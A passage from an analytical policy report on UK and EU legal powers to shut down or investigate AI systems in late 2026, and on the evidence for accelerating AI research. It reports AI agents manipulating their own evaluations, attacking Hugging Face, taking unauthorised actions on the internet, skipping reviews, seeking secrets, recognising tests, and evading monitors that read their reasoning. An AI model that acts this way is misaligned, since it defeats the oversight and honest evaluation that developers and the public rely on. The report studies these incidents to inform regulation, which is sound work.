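Sobel's amendment contains none of the 2004 Act's conditions of necessity, urgency and due proportion. It calls the powers "last-resort" but does not require ministers to try anything else first. The Human Rights Act would fill part of the gap. A shutdown would interfere with the operator's property, so ministers would have to show that it was proportionate.

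Parliament would have less control than it has under the 2004 Act. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving a direction and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to approve the direction, and it would have no expiry date. Ministers could therefore keep a shutdown in force more easily than emergency regulations, although the power would be harder to use.

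The drafting is less generous to operators than Computer Weekly's report that they would receive as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The express right to go to court applies when ministers close premises or turn off systems because they believe an operator has broken, or may be about to break, the preparation rules. Ministers must then give the operator written notice of what they have done, with reasons, as soon as reasonably practicable. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones or order compensation.

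An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction would have no such right under the amendment. It would have to seek judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions, which seldom leads to compensation. This looks like an oversight, because an operator that cooperated would be worse off than one suspected of an offence.

The preparation rules are the best part of the proposal because they would achieve things that an emergency law ministers first use in the middle of a crisis cannot. Data centre operators would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, provide secure communication channels for ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work.

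### The version in the House of Lords

The Commons finished its work on the Bill on 16 June without adding Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar one in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives his text as it stood on 14 August. He kept the three-part definition of an emergency but extended the power to AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale". His clause would place duties on the companies that deploy those systems as well as on data centres. Anyone who broke the preparation rules could face up to two years in prison.

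He also changed the cause, so that the AI system behind the compromise could be one "operating from data centres or deployed on a substantial scale". Because of the "or", this would cover a model that its developer had never released, if it ran in a data centre and had already compromised a network. The minister could then shut down the data centre, but could shut down the model alone only if it was in wide use. The models behind the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 were still under evaluation, so this version fitted that incident better than Sobel's did.

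In the August text, the duty to give notice mistakenly referred to the subsection that sets the penalties, apparently because the numbering had changed since the Commons version. Lawyers could have corrected this easily if ministers had accepted the idea.

Other peers sought a less drastic power. Lord Tarassenko cited the July attack in proposing amendments to give AISI statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

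Sobel put forward a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without government support.

### The government's objection about reach

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Lord Clement-Jones calling his proposal a "vital safety net" for stopping a "runaway system" before it damaged critical infrastructure. The government rejected the proposal, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The objection is that blocking a model in Britain does little if the model still runs elsewhere.

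A strong objection to using a kill switch against recursive self-improvement is that a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. Even if the model were running in a London data centre, its developer could probably move the work abroad, unless the only copy was in that data centre.

The objection is weaker against having any such power at all. If criminals were using a British data centre to attack hospitals, closing it might stop or at least slow the attack. Miotti had already argued, in support of Sobel's amendment, that the UK is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut down threats on its own soil. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but thought it dealt with only half the problem, and wanted the UK to reduce its dependence on foreign technology companies as well. Vaz (2026) reports in *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and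 Information Systems) Bill* that the Commons had already voted in June, by 255 to 77, against requiring a government strategy on such dependence.

A shutdown could also cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Mondaq points out that an outage at a data centre serving banks or large cloud companies affects people far beyond the building. A minister who closed one to contain an AI system might cut off a payment network or a hospital's access to its records. Under the Human Rights Act, a judge would ask why the minister had not shut down only the AI system, and the answer might depend on whether the operator had installed a way to do that.

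### National-security directions

The government had already proposed a power that partly avoids the problem of reach, because ministers would give directions to a foreign company's British customers. Part 4 of the Bill lets ministers give organisations binding directions on national security grounds. In August 2026 the government proposed adding "vendor-related directions", which concern the suppliers that essential services use. Ministers were mainly concerned about suppliers connected to hostile states. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the powers would let the government "act before a threat materializes", according to ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*.

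The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains a proposed power to direct an organisation not to use a product, or to remove, disable or modify it. To give a direction, the Secretary of State must consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from the organisation's use of goods, services or facilities supplied by another person, who can be based anywhere. The Secretary of State must also consider the direction "necessary having regard to that risk" and its requirements "proportionate to what is sought to be achieved".

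The wording does not mention AI, but an AI model supplied to a power company would presumably count as a service. If AISI found that an American model tended to ignore limits on what it could access, a minister could direct electricity companies to stop using it in their control systems, without waiting for an incident. "Could arise" is a much lower trigger than an existing compromise with a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, and unlike the 2004 Act, it does not require the danger to be about to occur. The minister would still have to explain how using the model in those networks endangered national security, and a general fear about accelerating research would not be enough.

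Every direction here must meet the familiar tests of being "necessary" and "proportionate", which is stricter than what the 2004 Act requires of each rule. The word "considers" leaves the first judgement to the minister, but courts would probably treat it much as they treat "satisfied" and expect the minister to have a reasonable basis for that judgement.

The closest precedent is *Bank Mellat*, which the Treasury lost because it could not explain why it had singled out one Iranian bank and because it had not let the bank respond first. A ban on one developer's model would raise the same questions if rival models had the same fault. The government's text partly addresses this by requiring ministers to consult the supplier where practicable and to give reasons for the direction, though both duties have exceptions for national security.

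Ministers could forbid an organisation to disclose that a direction exists if they considered this necessary and proportionate, which could weaken outside checks. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations specifying who could receive vendor-related directions, but would not vote on each direction. During the Commons committee stage, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise even redacted national-security directions, and the minister said yes. Spencer later complained that a follow-up letter was "slightly different" because it described only the government's "default position", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

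These directions could keep a model out of British power stations and hospitals, but they would not stop its developer from training a successor.

### The clause on losing control of an AI agent

By October the government accepted that the Bill needed something specific on AI. On 12 October the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that ministers were considering how to improve understanding of "AI cyber and loss of control risks" and protection against them, including how to identify and report near misses. He also said that officials were planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

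ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, as saying that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also worried that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of the incidents, and not on the AI companies.

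The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. Ministers would consult the industry and set the details through secondary legislation, which is made under the Act once it is law. Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, says the clause would allow officials to collect information about incidents that result from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

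This investigative power needs a much less serious trigger than a shutdown power, but it still requires an incident with a particular cause. Officials may need a company's records to find out whether anyone had lost control of an agent, so it matters a great deal how sure of the cause they must be before they can ask for those records.

Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause was far too broad. She said it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. The Bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. She also objected that the government had introduced the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it.

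She feared that developers would keep their best models out of Britain, which has no general-purpose model developer and needs foreign models to find weaknesses in its software. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. Those delays happened before the new clause existed, so they cannot show what it would do. Her complaint about process is more persuasive, because ministers were asking Parliament to approve a power over foreign companies before settling the detail.

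Miller, writing after MPs debated the Bill in late November, thought the clause was too weak. His company, HelmGuard, had found its AI agents skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. One tried to obtain secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. No incident followed, so the company would not have to report it. Miller also objected to the word "loss", because a business that never supervised its agents has no oversight to lose. In the debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

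Near misses matter because an agent that fails to do damage today may show what a stronger one would do. The Bill did cover some near misses. As it stood in August, its definition of a data centre incident included events that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, proposed deleting those words, so she evidently thought the Bill already required too much. A software company like Miller's would not benefit from that definition unless it ran a data centre large enough for the Bill to cover.

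Smith and Miller were partly addressing different questions. Smith was concerned with how far the government could reach once it decided to investigate, and Miller with how often it would have a reason to. The clause probably gives the government broad powers to investigate but few occasions to use them. If nothing had gone wrong, neither the clause nor the kill switch amendments would require a company to report that its models had begun to do most of its research.

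### Whether the Bill has become law

The Bill had apparently not become law by 1 December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* called it "upcoming". If it had not, none of its powers was in force when Burnham read out AISI's warning on 30 November. After the Bill passes, ministers will still have to consult on the AI clause and make the secondary legislation.

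## The evidence of accelerating AI progress at the end of 2026

No British law required an AI developer to tell the government how much of its research its own models were doing. A minister who wanted to know in early December 2026 had to rely on AISI's tests, figures that companies chose to release, reports of incidents and the opinions of people in the field. The EU's AI Office had the same material, plus whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had told it in answer to its questions. Most of this evidence concerns what models can do or how much work they carry out, and far less concerns the subject of a claim of acceleration, which is how fast research is moving.

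### AISI's letter and the Prime Minister's statement

The most important official document is the four-page letter to Burnham from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute. According to Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of research into advanced models and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

Their main claim was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted by The Straits Times. They thought automated research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but did not claim to know when this would happen or how large the effect would be. Inc. Russia lists three things they thought might slow the process: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the models' inability to interpret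 ambiguous results by themselves. The last could matter a great deal, because experiments often give unclear results and somebody has to decide what to try next.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer*, published a day after the letter's date, says that in late 2026 people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. AISI uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, so by its definition recursive self-improvement had not begun.

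AISI was more definite about safety, telling Burnham that current techniques have "significant limitations". HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, adds that no known method can fully ensure that models act as their developers intend. The directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If they are right, the absence of such signs should give a government little reassurance, though it is not evidence of danger either.

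Burnham's statement of 30 November was more confident than the letter's "highly uncertain" forecast. In the version 10 Downing Street released, he said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. He had talked to the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind two days earlier. His statement matters politically but adds little evidence, because he based it on AISI's advice and conversations with developers. The letter and the statement are not independent warnings, since they rely on much of the same evidence.

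### What AISI measured

AISI's best evidence of acceleration comes from cyber security. The institute measures the longest hacking tasks that models can complete without help, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and progress was faster still with the strongest models released since then, according to ITPro.

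Shortening the doubling time for task length from eight months to five raises annual growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.3-fold. Growth is rapid even when the doubling time is steady, and a shrinking doubling time means growth is accelerating. The figures come from a public body that tested the models directly, so they do not depend on what a company says about its own work.

The AI Security Institute's tests have limits. It calls them a "narrow cyber suite", and a model could become much better at breaking into computers without becoming much better at designing AI, which requires researchers to choose between uncertain ideas and wait for expensive experiments. The trend also does not show what caused it. Developers may have spent more on computing power, found better training methods or given their models more practice at hacking. Any of these would shorten the doubling time even if people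 did all the research.

This kind of measurement also has a ceiling. Once models can finish almost every long task in a set, the set no longer shows how far they have advanced, and testers have to write harder tasks and measure how long people take to do them. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, has the same problem. Near the ceiling, a small change in the results can greatly change the estimated trend, so the newest and most alarming figures tend to be the least reliable.

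By April, AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially more capable at cyber attack than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In one of the company's internal tests, it ran code of its own choosing on a target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also notes that the 15 hardest challenges in an outside evaluation remained unsolved, and that no model broke into a fully protected target.

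AISI can test only the models it receives. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If companies withhold their strongest models, an official trend line may lag actual progress by months.

### What the developers report

The letter's best-known figure comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. Claude contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of the research, but Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing a new model, according to Inc. Russia.

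The striking rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the speed of the whole programme. If the percentages correspond to working time and Claude's 26 per cent took no time, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the programme would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads the easier tasks, or if everybody is waiting for computing power. The percentages also depend heavily on Anthropic's own definition of leading.

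By OpenAI's count, its average researcher at the start of the year directed about half an eight-hour day of AI agents' work for each day of their own. By the autumn the figure was almost six days, a twelvefold rise. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reports that the agents completed nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. The rest either needed human help or failed.

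Agent hours measure effort, not usefulness. An agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that a good researcher would have rejected in ten minutes, and cheap labour makes such waste more likely. OpenAI's spending is somewhat better evidence that the work is useful. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares. A company is unlikely to devote that much computing power to work it considers useless. But OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, and it may be investing in gains it only hopes for.

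OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document dated 17 November, has a chapter on self-improvement. In a passage that thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classifies GPT-6.2 Astra under its own safety rules as its "first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement". The lighter model released alongside it, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach that threshold.

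Infobae explains the threshold as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems, which is far short of improving them alone. The framework also has a higher level, Critical, which Astra reached for cyber security but not for self-improvement. The classification is valuable evidence because it concerns a named model and OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid it. In response, before using the model more widely for its own programming, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

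None of these company figures measures the speed of progress. METR, which is independent of the developers, used internal data to estimate that automation was making models improve about twice as fast as before, according to ai-monitor. The estimate is the closest to direct evidence of acceleration, but it depends on information that the companies hold. If the pace doubled at Anthropic, much of the gain would have come from work people still lead, since the share led by Claude could not account for it.

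Even an accurate estimate of this kind would not show a feedback loop, because research could double in speed once and then stay at that speed. To show a loop, METR would have to measure again after the next generation of models and find that research had sped up further, for reasons other than more chips and staff.

### Whether people can still supervise the research

AISI warns of a race between capability and control, so evidence about supervision matters as much as evidence about speed. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, an automated monitor flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them.

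Automated monitors raise many false alarms, and Anthropic may have chosen the 50 carefully, so it did not necessarily miss 99,950 serious problems. But at that ratio a human reader cannot be the main safeguard, and in practice one AI system has to check another.

AISI's tests raise doubts about this arrangement. When it used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for misconduct by another model, Astra missed 19 per cent of the known violations. When Astra could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51 per cent, which suggests that a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to dismiss a real violation. The miss rate for violations AISI did not already know about could be higher or lower.

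Astra also showed that it recognised a test in 85 per cent of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently elsewhere, so good test results prove less than they seem to, though bad results remain informative. In some of OpenAI's own tests, but not all, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to thezvi.

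These measurements support the letter's claim about weak control better than the cyber trend supports the letter's claim about speed. They are also the easiest results for a regulator to tie to a particular model.

### The incidents of 2026

In July around 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor.

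The attack shows that a leading developer could lose track of a large group of agents for days, but not whether AI research is getting faster. It also matters for how far to trust research by agents, because laboratories rely on test scores to decide which ideas work. Agents that manipulate scores could pass hidden faults on to the next model. They could also make research appear to be going better than it is, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be false.

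The AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate of roughly 8 per cent cannot be applied to ordinary use. But the incident shows that the behaviour was not confined to one company's test environment.

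Developers have shown that they can respond. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

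The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions differs because the suspected attackers are people using AI as a tool. The department announced disruption on 27 November and later confirmed a cyberattack. Burnham inferred the use of AI from the attack's speed and nature, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The government had not named any AI tool. Benefits and pensions were still being paid, and the department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

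Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and organisations may be more likely to report attacks as AI-assisted once ministers and newspapers are talking about them. The centre said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new and gained no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

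If AI enabled the attack on the department, the attack is evidence that existing models help criminals or hostile states. It could have happened without any automation of AI research. It is relevant to acceleration mainly because it shows one way better models could do more damage.

### What experts infer

Whether these observations point to a self-sustaining process is a matter of expert judgement, and experts disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop on how far AI research could be automated. Much of the disagreement there came from the participants' different assumptions. The workshop predates most of the figures in AISI's letter, but those figures do not test the central assumption.

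That assumption is about how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to build a new model, and each model doubles the speed of its research. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, the next model arrives after six months and the one after that in three. If the work doubles each time, every model still takes twelve months, even though AI does more of the research each time. If the work triples each time, the wait grows to eighteen months and then to twenty-seven.

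All three laboratories could truthfully report that AI was doing a fast-growing share of their research, yet only the first would have a self-sustaining acceleration. To tell them apart, a government would need to know both how much AI speeds up research and how much more work each improvement takes. The developers' figures give some indication of the speed-up but almost none of the added work. They therefore cannot rule out the slowdown that AISI says is possible.

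Some of the starkest expert statements do not address whether AI progress is accelerating. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell. His view deserves attention because he works on the problem inside a leading company, but his figure combines judgements about speed, control and harm, and nobody can tell how much each contributes. Jacob Coxon, who has left Anthropic, made a narrower forecast. He told the BBC that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some extremely severe, and mentioned self-copying AI worms. His forecast is more useful to an official because events could prove it wrong within a year.

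### From faster research to a particular harm

The measured evidence consists mainly of AISI's cyber trend, its tests of Astra and what investigators established about the incidents. The developers report their own automation figures, which outsiders cannot easily check. METR's estimate of doubled speed falls between measured and self-reported evidence, because METR is independent but used data from inside the companies. Nobody has measured a self-sustaining loop, though AISI and others infer that one may be approaching.

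There is also a gap between faster research and harm, because a more capable model hurts people only if somebody misuses it, or if it acts against its developer's wishes and has access to something that matters. AISI's primer lists attacks on computers and biological misuse as dangerous abilities that could arrive earlier. Harm could plausibly happen this way, and the recent attacks make the computer case easy to picture. But the evidence does not identify a model, a target or a date, and nobody can calculate from it how much more likely a disaster becomes when research runs twice as fast.

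Other evidence could narrow this gap. For example, a laboratory might find that a model used in its research had altered its successor's training without permission, or an evaluation might show that a named model could disable a hospital's systems and escape the controls meant to stop it. An official would learn more about a specific danger from either finding than from another rise in the share of research that AI leads.

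## How each test would treat that evidence

A minister who read AISI's letter in early December 2026 would have needed to know which powers the evidence already supported, and what further evidence would support using the others. No known ruling or legal opinion answers that question, so the conclusions below are this report's analysis, and a judge could reasonably reach different ones. The closest published commentary, Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, describes the grounds on which governments can order technology to be shut down as "muddled and fragmented".

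The answers depend heavily on the facts, so this section defines three situations. The *December evidence* is what the British and EU authorities had at the start of December: AISI's letter and cyber trend, the developers' figures on automated research, the escapes from test environments, and the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

The *confirmed doubling* is hypothetical. An American developer reports that AI has doubled the pace of its research and that the faster pace has lasted six months. AISI inspects the company's records and agrees. People still set the research priorities, and no harm has occurred.

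The *hospital outage*, also hypothetical, adds an incident to the confirmed doubling. An AI agent running on the developer's latest public model disables the software that hospitals in north-west England and the Netherlands use to prescribe drugs. Surgeons cancel operations, and engineers expect repairs to take ten days.

Each test has the same decision-makers and reviewers in every situation. Under the 2004 Act, ministers decide, and Parliament and the High Court review their decisions. Under Article 15, a national government decides, and its own courts and the Strasbourg court review. Under the AI Act, the Commission decides and the EU's courts review.

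### The December evidence

Ministers using the 2004 Act would first have to identify the emergency. Loss of human control over AI would not be enough, because it is not on the Act's list of harms. They could argue that automated research is producing better hacking tools that may soon disrupt hospitals, payments or power supplies. It would help their case that the National Cyber Security Centre, according to The Straits Times, has said Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure in the next two years.

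The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions would help ministers less than they might hope. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Burnham told MPs payments were continuing. If millions of people had stopped receiving benefits, ministers could have pointed to a disrupted supply of money, which is on the list. The attack showed only that such a disruption was possible.

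A minister could probably be "satisfied" that AI-assisted hacking threatens serious damage. The passages Burnham read out called it "highly uncertain" how far the automation of research would go, but the threat from hacking does not depend on a self-sustaining loop. But if the emergency is hacking, the regulations must deal with hacking. Ministers could order hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems, but they would struggle to explain why the same emergency required a halt to AI research.

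Urgency is the harder condition to meet. A two-year warning gives Parliament plenty of time to legislate, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was apparently still before it. Parliament can also act quickly, as it did with the Coronavirus Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* describes the emergency powers as a last resort for "the most serious of emergencies". Burnham's preference for voluntary steps did not suggest he thought the situation had become that serious.

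Supporters of emergency regulations would answer that the last good chance to act might pass unnoticed. According to UA.News's summary of a Politico report, Burnham said that waiting until the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 to respond would be too late. AISI had also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun. Both points are reasons to act within weeks or months, but neither shows that Parliament is too slow, which the Act requires. On the December evidence, emergency regulations would therefore probably fail on urgency, even if a court accepted that there was an emergency.

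A derogation under Article 15 would face a more basic difficulty, because the government would have to show an actual or imminent danger to the organised life of the nation. It could make part of that case. The European Court of Human Rights does not require states to wait for a disaster before derogating. It also accepted the attempted military coup in Turkey in 2016 as a public emergency, which supports the view that a danger to a country's institutions can count as much as a danger to lives. An AI system that took decisions away from an elected government would be such a danger.

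In Turkey, however, soldiers had already tried to seize power, whereas AISI had not identified an AI system that was trying to do so or a date by which one might. A court would have to accept an inference about systems that nobody had built yet, from advice presented as highly uncertain. The derogation would probably fail. In Armenia's case in 2021, the Court found no emergency and so did not go on to ask whether the measures were strictly required.

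Of the three, only the AI Act clearly allowed action in December. The Commission had already sent its first information requests, and the scientific panel could also have issued a qualified alert about GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI had placed the model at its High threshold for self-improvement. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A sceptic could argue that skill at AI research is not yet such a risk, but AISI's finding that Astra often missed another model's misconduct would strengthen the suspicion.

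The AI Office could then have opened an evaluation. The Commission could not have asked for mitigation on the ground of systemic risk until the Office had finished it. A recall before then would have relied on the disputed reading of Article 93 under which no evaluation is necessary, and a judge would have asked why the Commission had not tested the model first.

### A confirmed doubling, with no harm

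AISI's confirmation would remove one doubt, because ministers would no longer depend on a company's own account of its research. A challenger could not then easily argue that ministers had misread the evidence.

Suppose an official thinks it 60 per cent likely that a reported speed-up is real. She gives a 30 per cent chance to each of three further steps: that the speed-up becomes self-sustaining, that the resulting systems escape effective oversight, and that they do serious damage in Britain. Multiplying the four figures gives about 1.6 per cent. If AISI's confirmation makes her certain of the speed-up, the result rises to about 2.7 per cent. Her evidence is now much better, but almost all of it concerns a step she already thought likely.

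The 2004 Act sets no minimum probability, so a 2.7 per cent chance of catastrophe might count as a threat. But ministers would still have to connect the doubling to a harm listed in the Act and identify a present danger as well as a trend.

A faster pace does not create urgency by itself either. If the developer used to take twelve months to build a new model and now takes six, Parliament still has time to pass a bill before the next one arrives. A known date could create urgency. If the company planned to hand the direction of its research to its models next Monday, and its own engineers doubted that they could take it back, ministers could argue that their last good chance to prevent the damage would pass on Monday, even if the damage was a year away. The confirmed doubling does not provide such a date, so the regulations would probably still fail.

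The result under Article 15 would be the same as in December. The government would know more about the speed of research but would have no new evidence of a danger to the nation, because a company in California working twice as fast does not change British institutions.

In the EU, by contrast, the Commission could act before anyone was harmed. AISI's confirmation could not replace an evaluation by the AI Office, but it would be a very good reason to open one. The AI Office could ask which model was doing the research, how often people checked its work, and whether it behaved differently when it recognised a test.

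If the evaluation showed only that the model was a very productive researcher, the Commission should probably lose a challenge to a mitigation request, because the Act is concerned with foreseeable negative effects and faster research also brings benefits. If the evaluation showed that the model hid faults in the systems it helped to build, the Commission would have a serious and substantiated concern, even though nobody had yet been harmed. That finding would also satisfy the *Pfizer* rule against conjecture.

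This assumes the model is on the EU market. If the developer did its research with an unreleased model, the Act would probably apply to that model only late, through its successor.

### An agent disables hospital software

The outage would fairly clearly meet the main elements of the 2004 Act's test. The Act lists disruption to health services as a harm, the disruption is already occurring, and ten days without a working prescription system in a region of more than seven million people would very probably be serious. Ministers could be satisfied of this from what hospital managers told them, with little need for a forecast.

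If ministers needed to act before the developer or a hospital trust could, emergency regulations could direct a British data centre to cut off the agent, move patients between hospitals or requisition another firm's servers. Alex Sobel, whose proposed kill switch Parliament did not adopt, told MPs that Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency" (Parallel Parliament), which would be legally wrong in that case. Opponents of the regulations would argue that they were unnecessary because the developer could disable the agent and would have every reason to do so. If it did so within an hour, ministers might need powers only to keep the hospitals running, or none at all.

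Even if the outage were clearly an emergency, each regulation would have to address an "aspect or effect" of the outage. To stop the company's next training run as well, ministers would need to show that the run was part of the same danger. The doubling of the research pace does not show this, because an agent built on a slowly developed model could have done the same damage.

Investigators might establish the connection by finding that the agent escaped because the model had learned to disguise its actions from monitors, that the next model was inheriting this behaviour, and that the company planned to release that model within a fortnight. A second outage would then be a foreseeable part of the situation, and regulations to prevent it would be much easier to defend. Without such evidence, ministers would be using a real emergency to justify regulations against a different, less certain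 one.

A derogation would be arguable for the first time. The emergency would be actual, a regional crisis can be enough, and the Strasbourg court accepted a fairly modest threat in *Lawless*. But a regional outage with a known repair time does not obviously threaten the organised life of a community. People would still have police, courts, food and a government, and most patients would still get their drugs, if more slowly. Strikes and storms have caused comparable disruption without anyone suggesting that the life of the nation was in danger.

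The government would have a stronger case if the agent spread through several services and engineers could not say when they would regain control. Even then, it might gain nothing by derogating, since it did not need to derogate for a lockdown. The same reasoning would apply to the Dutch government, which would need powers under its own law.

Under the AI Act, the outage would speed up the Commission's work and might change which measures it could use. If patients suffered serious harm, the developer would have to report a serious incident. That duty would be less certain if every patient got treatment in time and engineers had the software working again in ten days, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers disruption of critical infrastructure only when it is both serious and irreversible.

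The Commission could use the Act's urgency exception to restrict the model immediately, though it would still need an evaluation before requesting a new safeguard against systemic risk. A judge would probably accept a temporary restriction while the AI Office carried out its tests, because hospitals could not prescribe.

Mondaq raises a possible jurisdictional problem with using EU powers when an AI system is hosted abroad but causes damage in the EU. The doubt is reasonable if the agent came from an American user and the model was never sold in Europe. It is much weaker for the model in this example, because the developer sells it in the EU and so has duties under the Act wherever its servers are.

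### Demanding information

An authority may act once it meets the legal test for using a power, but each measure it takes must also be proportionate. The least intrusive measure available is requiring a developer to answer questions.

An information request suits the aim well, because doubt is the main obstacle to every other measure. An authority could ask how much of the company's research its models lead, how much faster a new model is arriving as a result, what share of the agents' work people check, and when the next large training run begins. The burden on the company would be a few weeks of staff time and some risk to its trade secrets, though the authority could reduce that risk by limiting who reads the answers.

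Even on the December evidence, requiring companies to answer questions would very probably be proportionate. A company could argue that it would have answered a voluntary request. Burnham made such a request, and 10 Downing Street says that AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But experience suggests that requests are not always enough. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, and after the attack on Hugging Face a UK parliamentary committee asked what confidence ministers had in developers' pre-release safety evaluations.

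The EU can already put these questions to an American company that sells its models in Europe, and fine it for false answers. Britain cannot do this outside an emergency. A minister with emergency regulations could demand documents from the company's London office, but the relevant ones might be in San Francisco. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". That would give ministers some leverage over companies that want British customers, and an ordinary Act of Parliament could impose the condition without ministers having to claim an emergency.

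### Compulsory testing

Testing a model can reveal what the company's answers leave out, including things the company does not know. It is also more intrusive than asking questions, because the tester needs access to a valuable product. The tester might leak the product or cause an incident, as AISI's agents did in July when they acted on the open internet without authorisation.

Whether testing has to be compulsory depends on how well the voluntary system works, and the evidence is mixed. The Cabinet Office said in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model, though the Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with the company.

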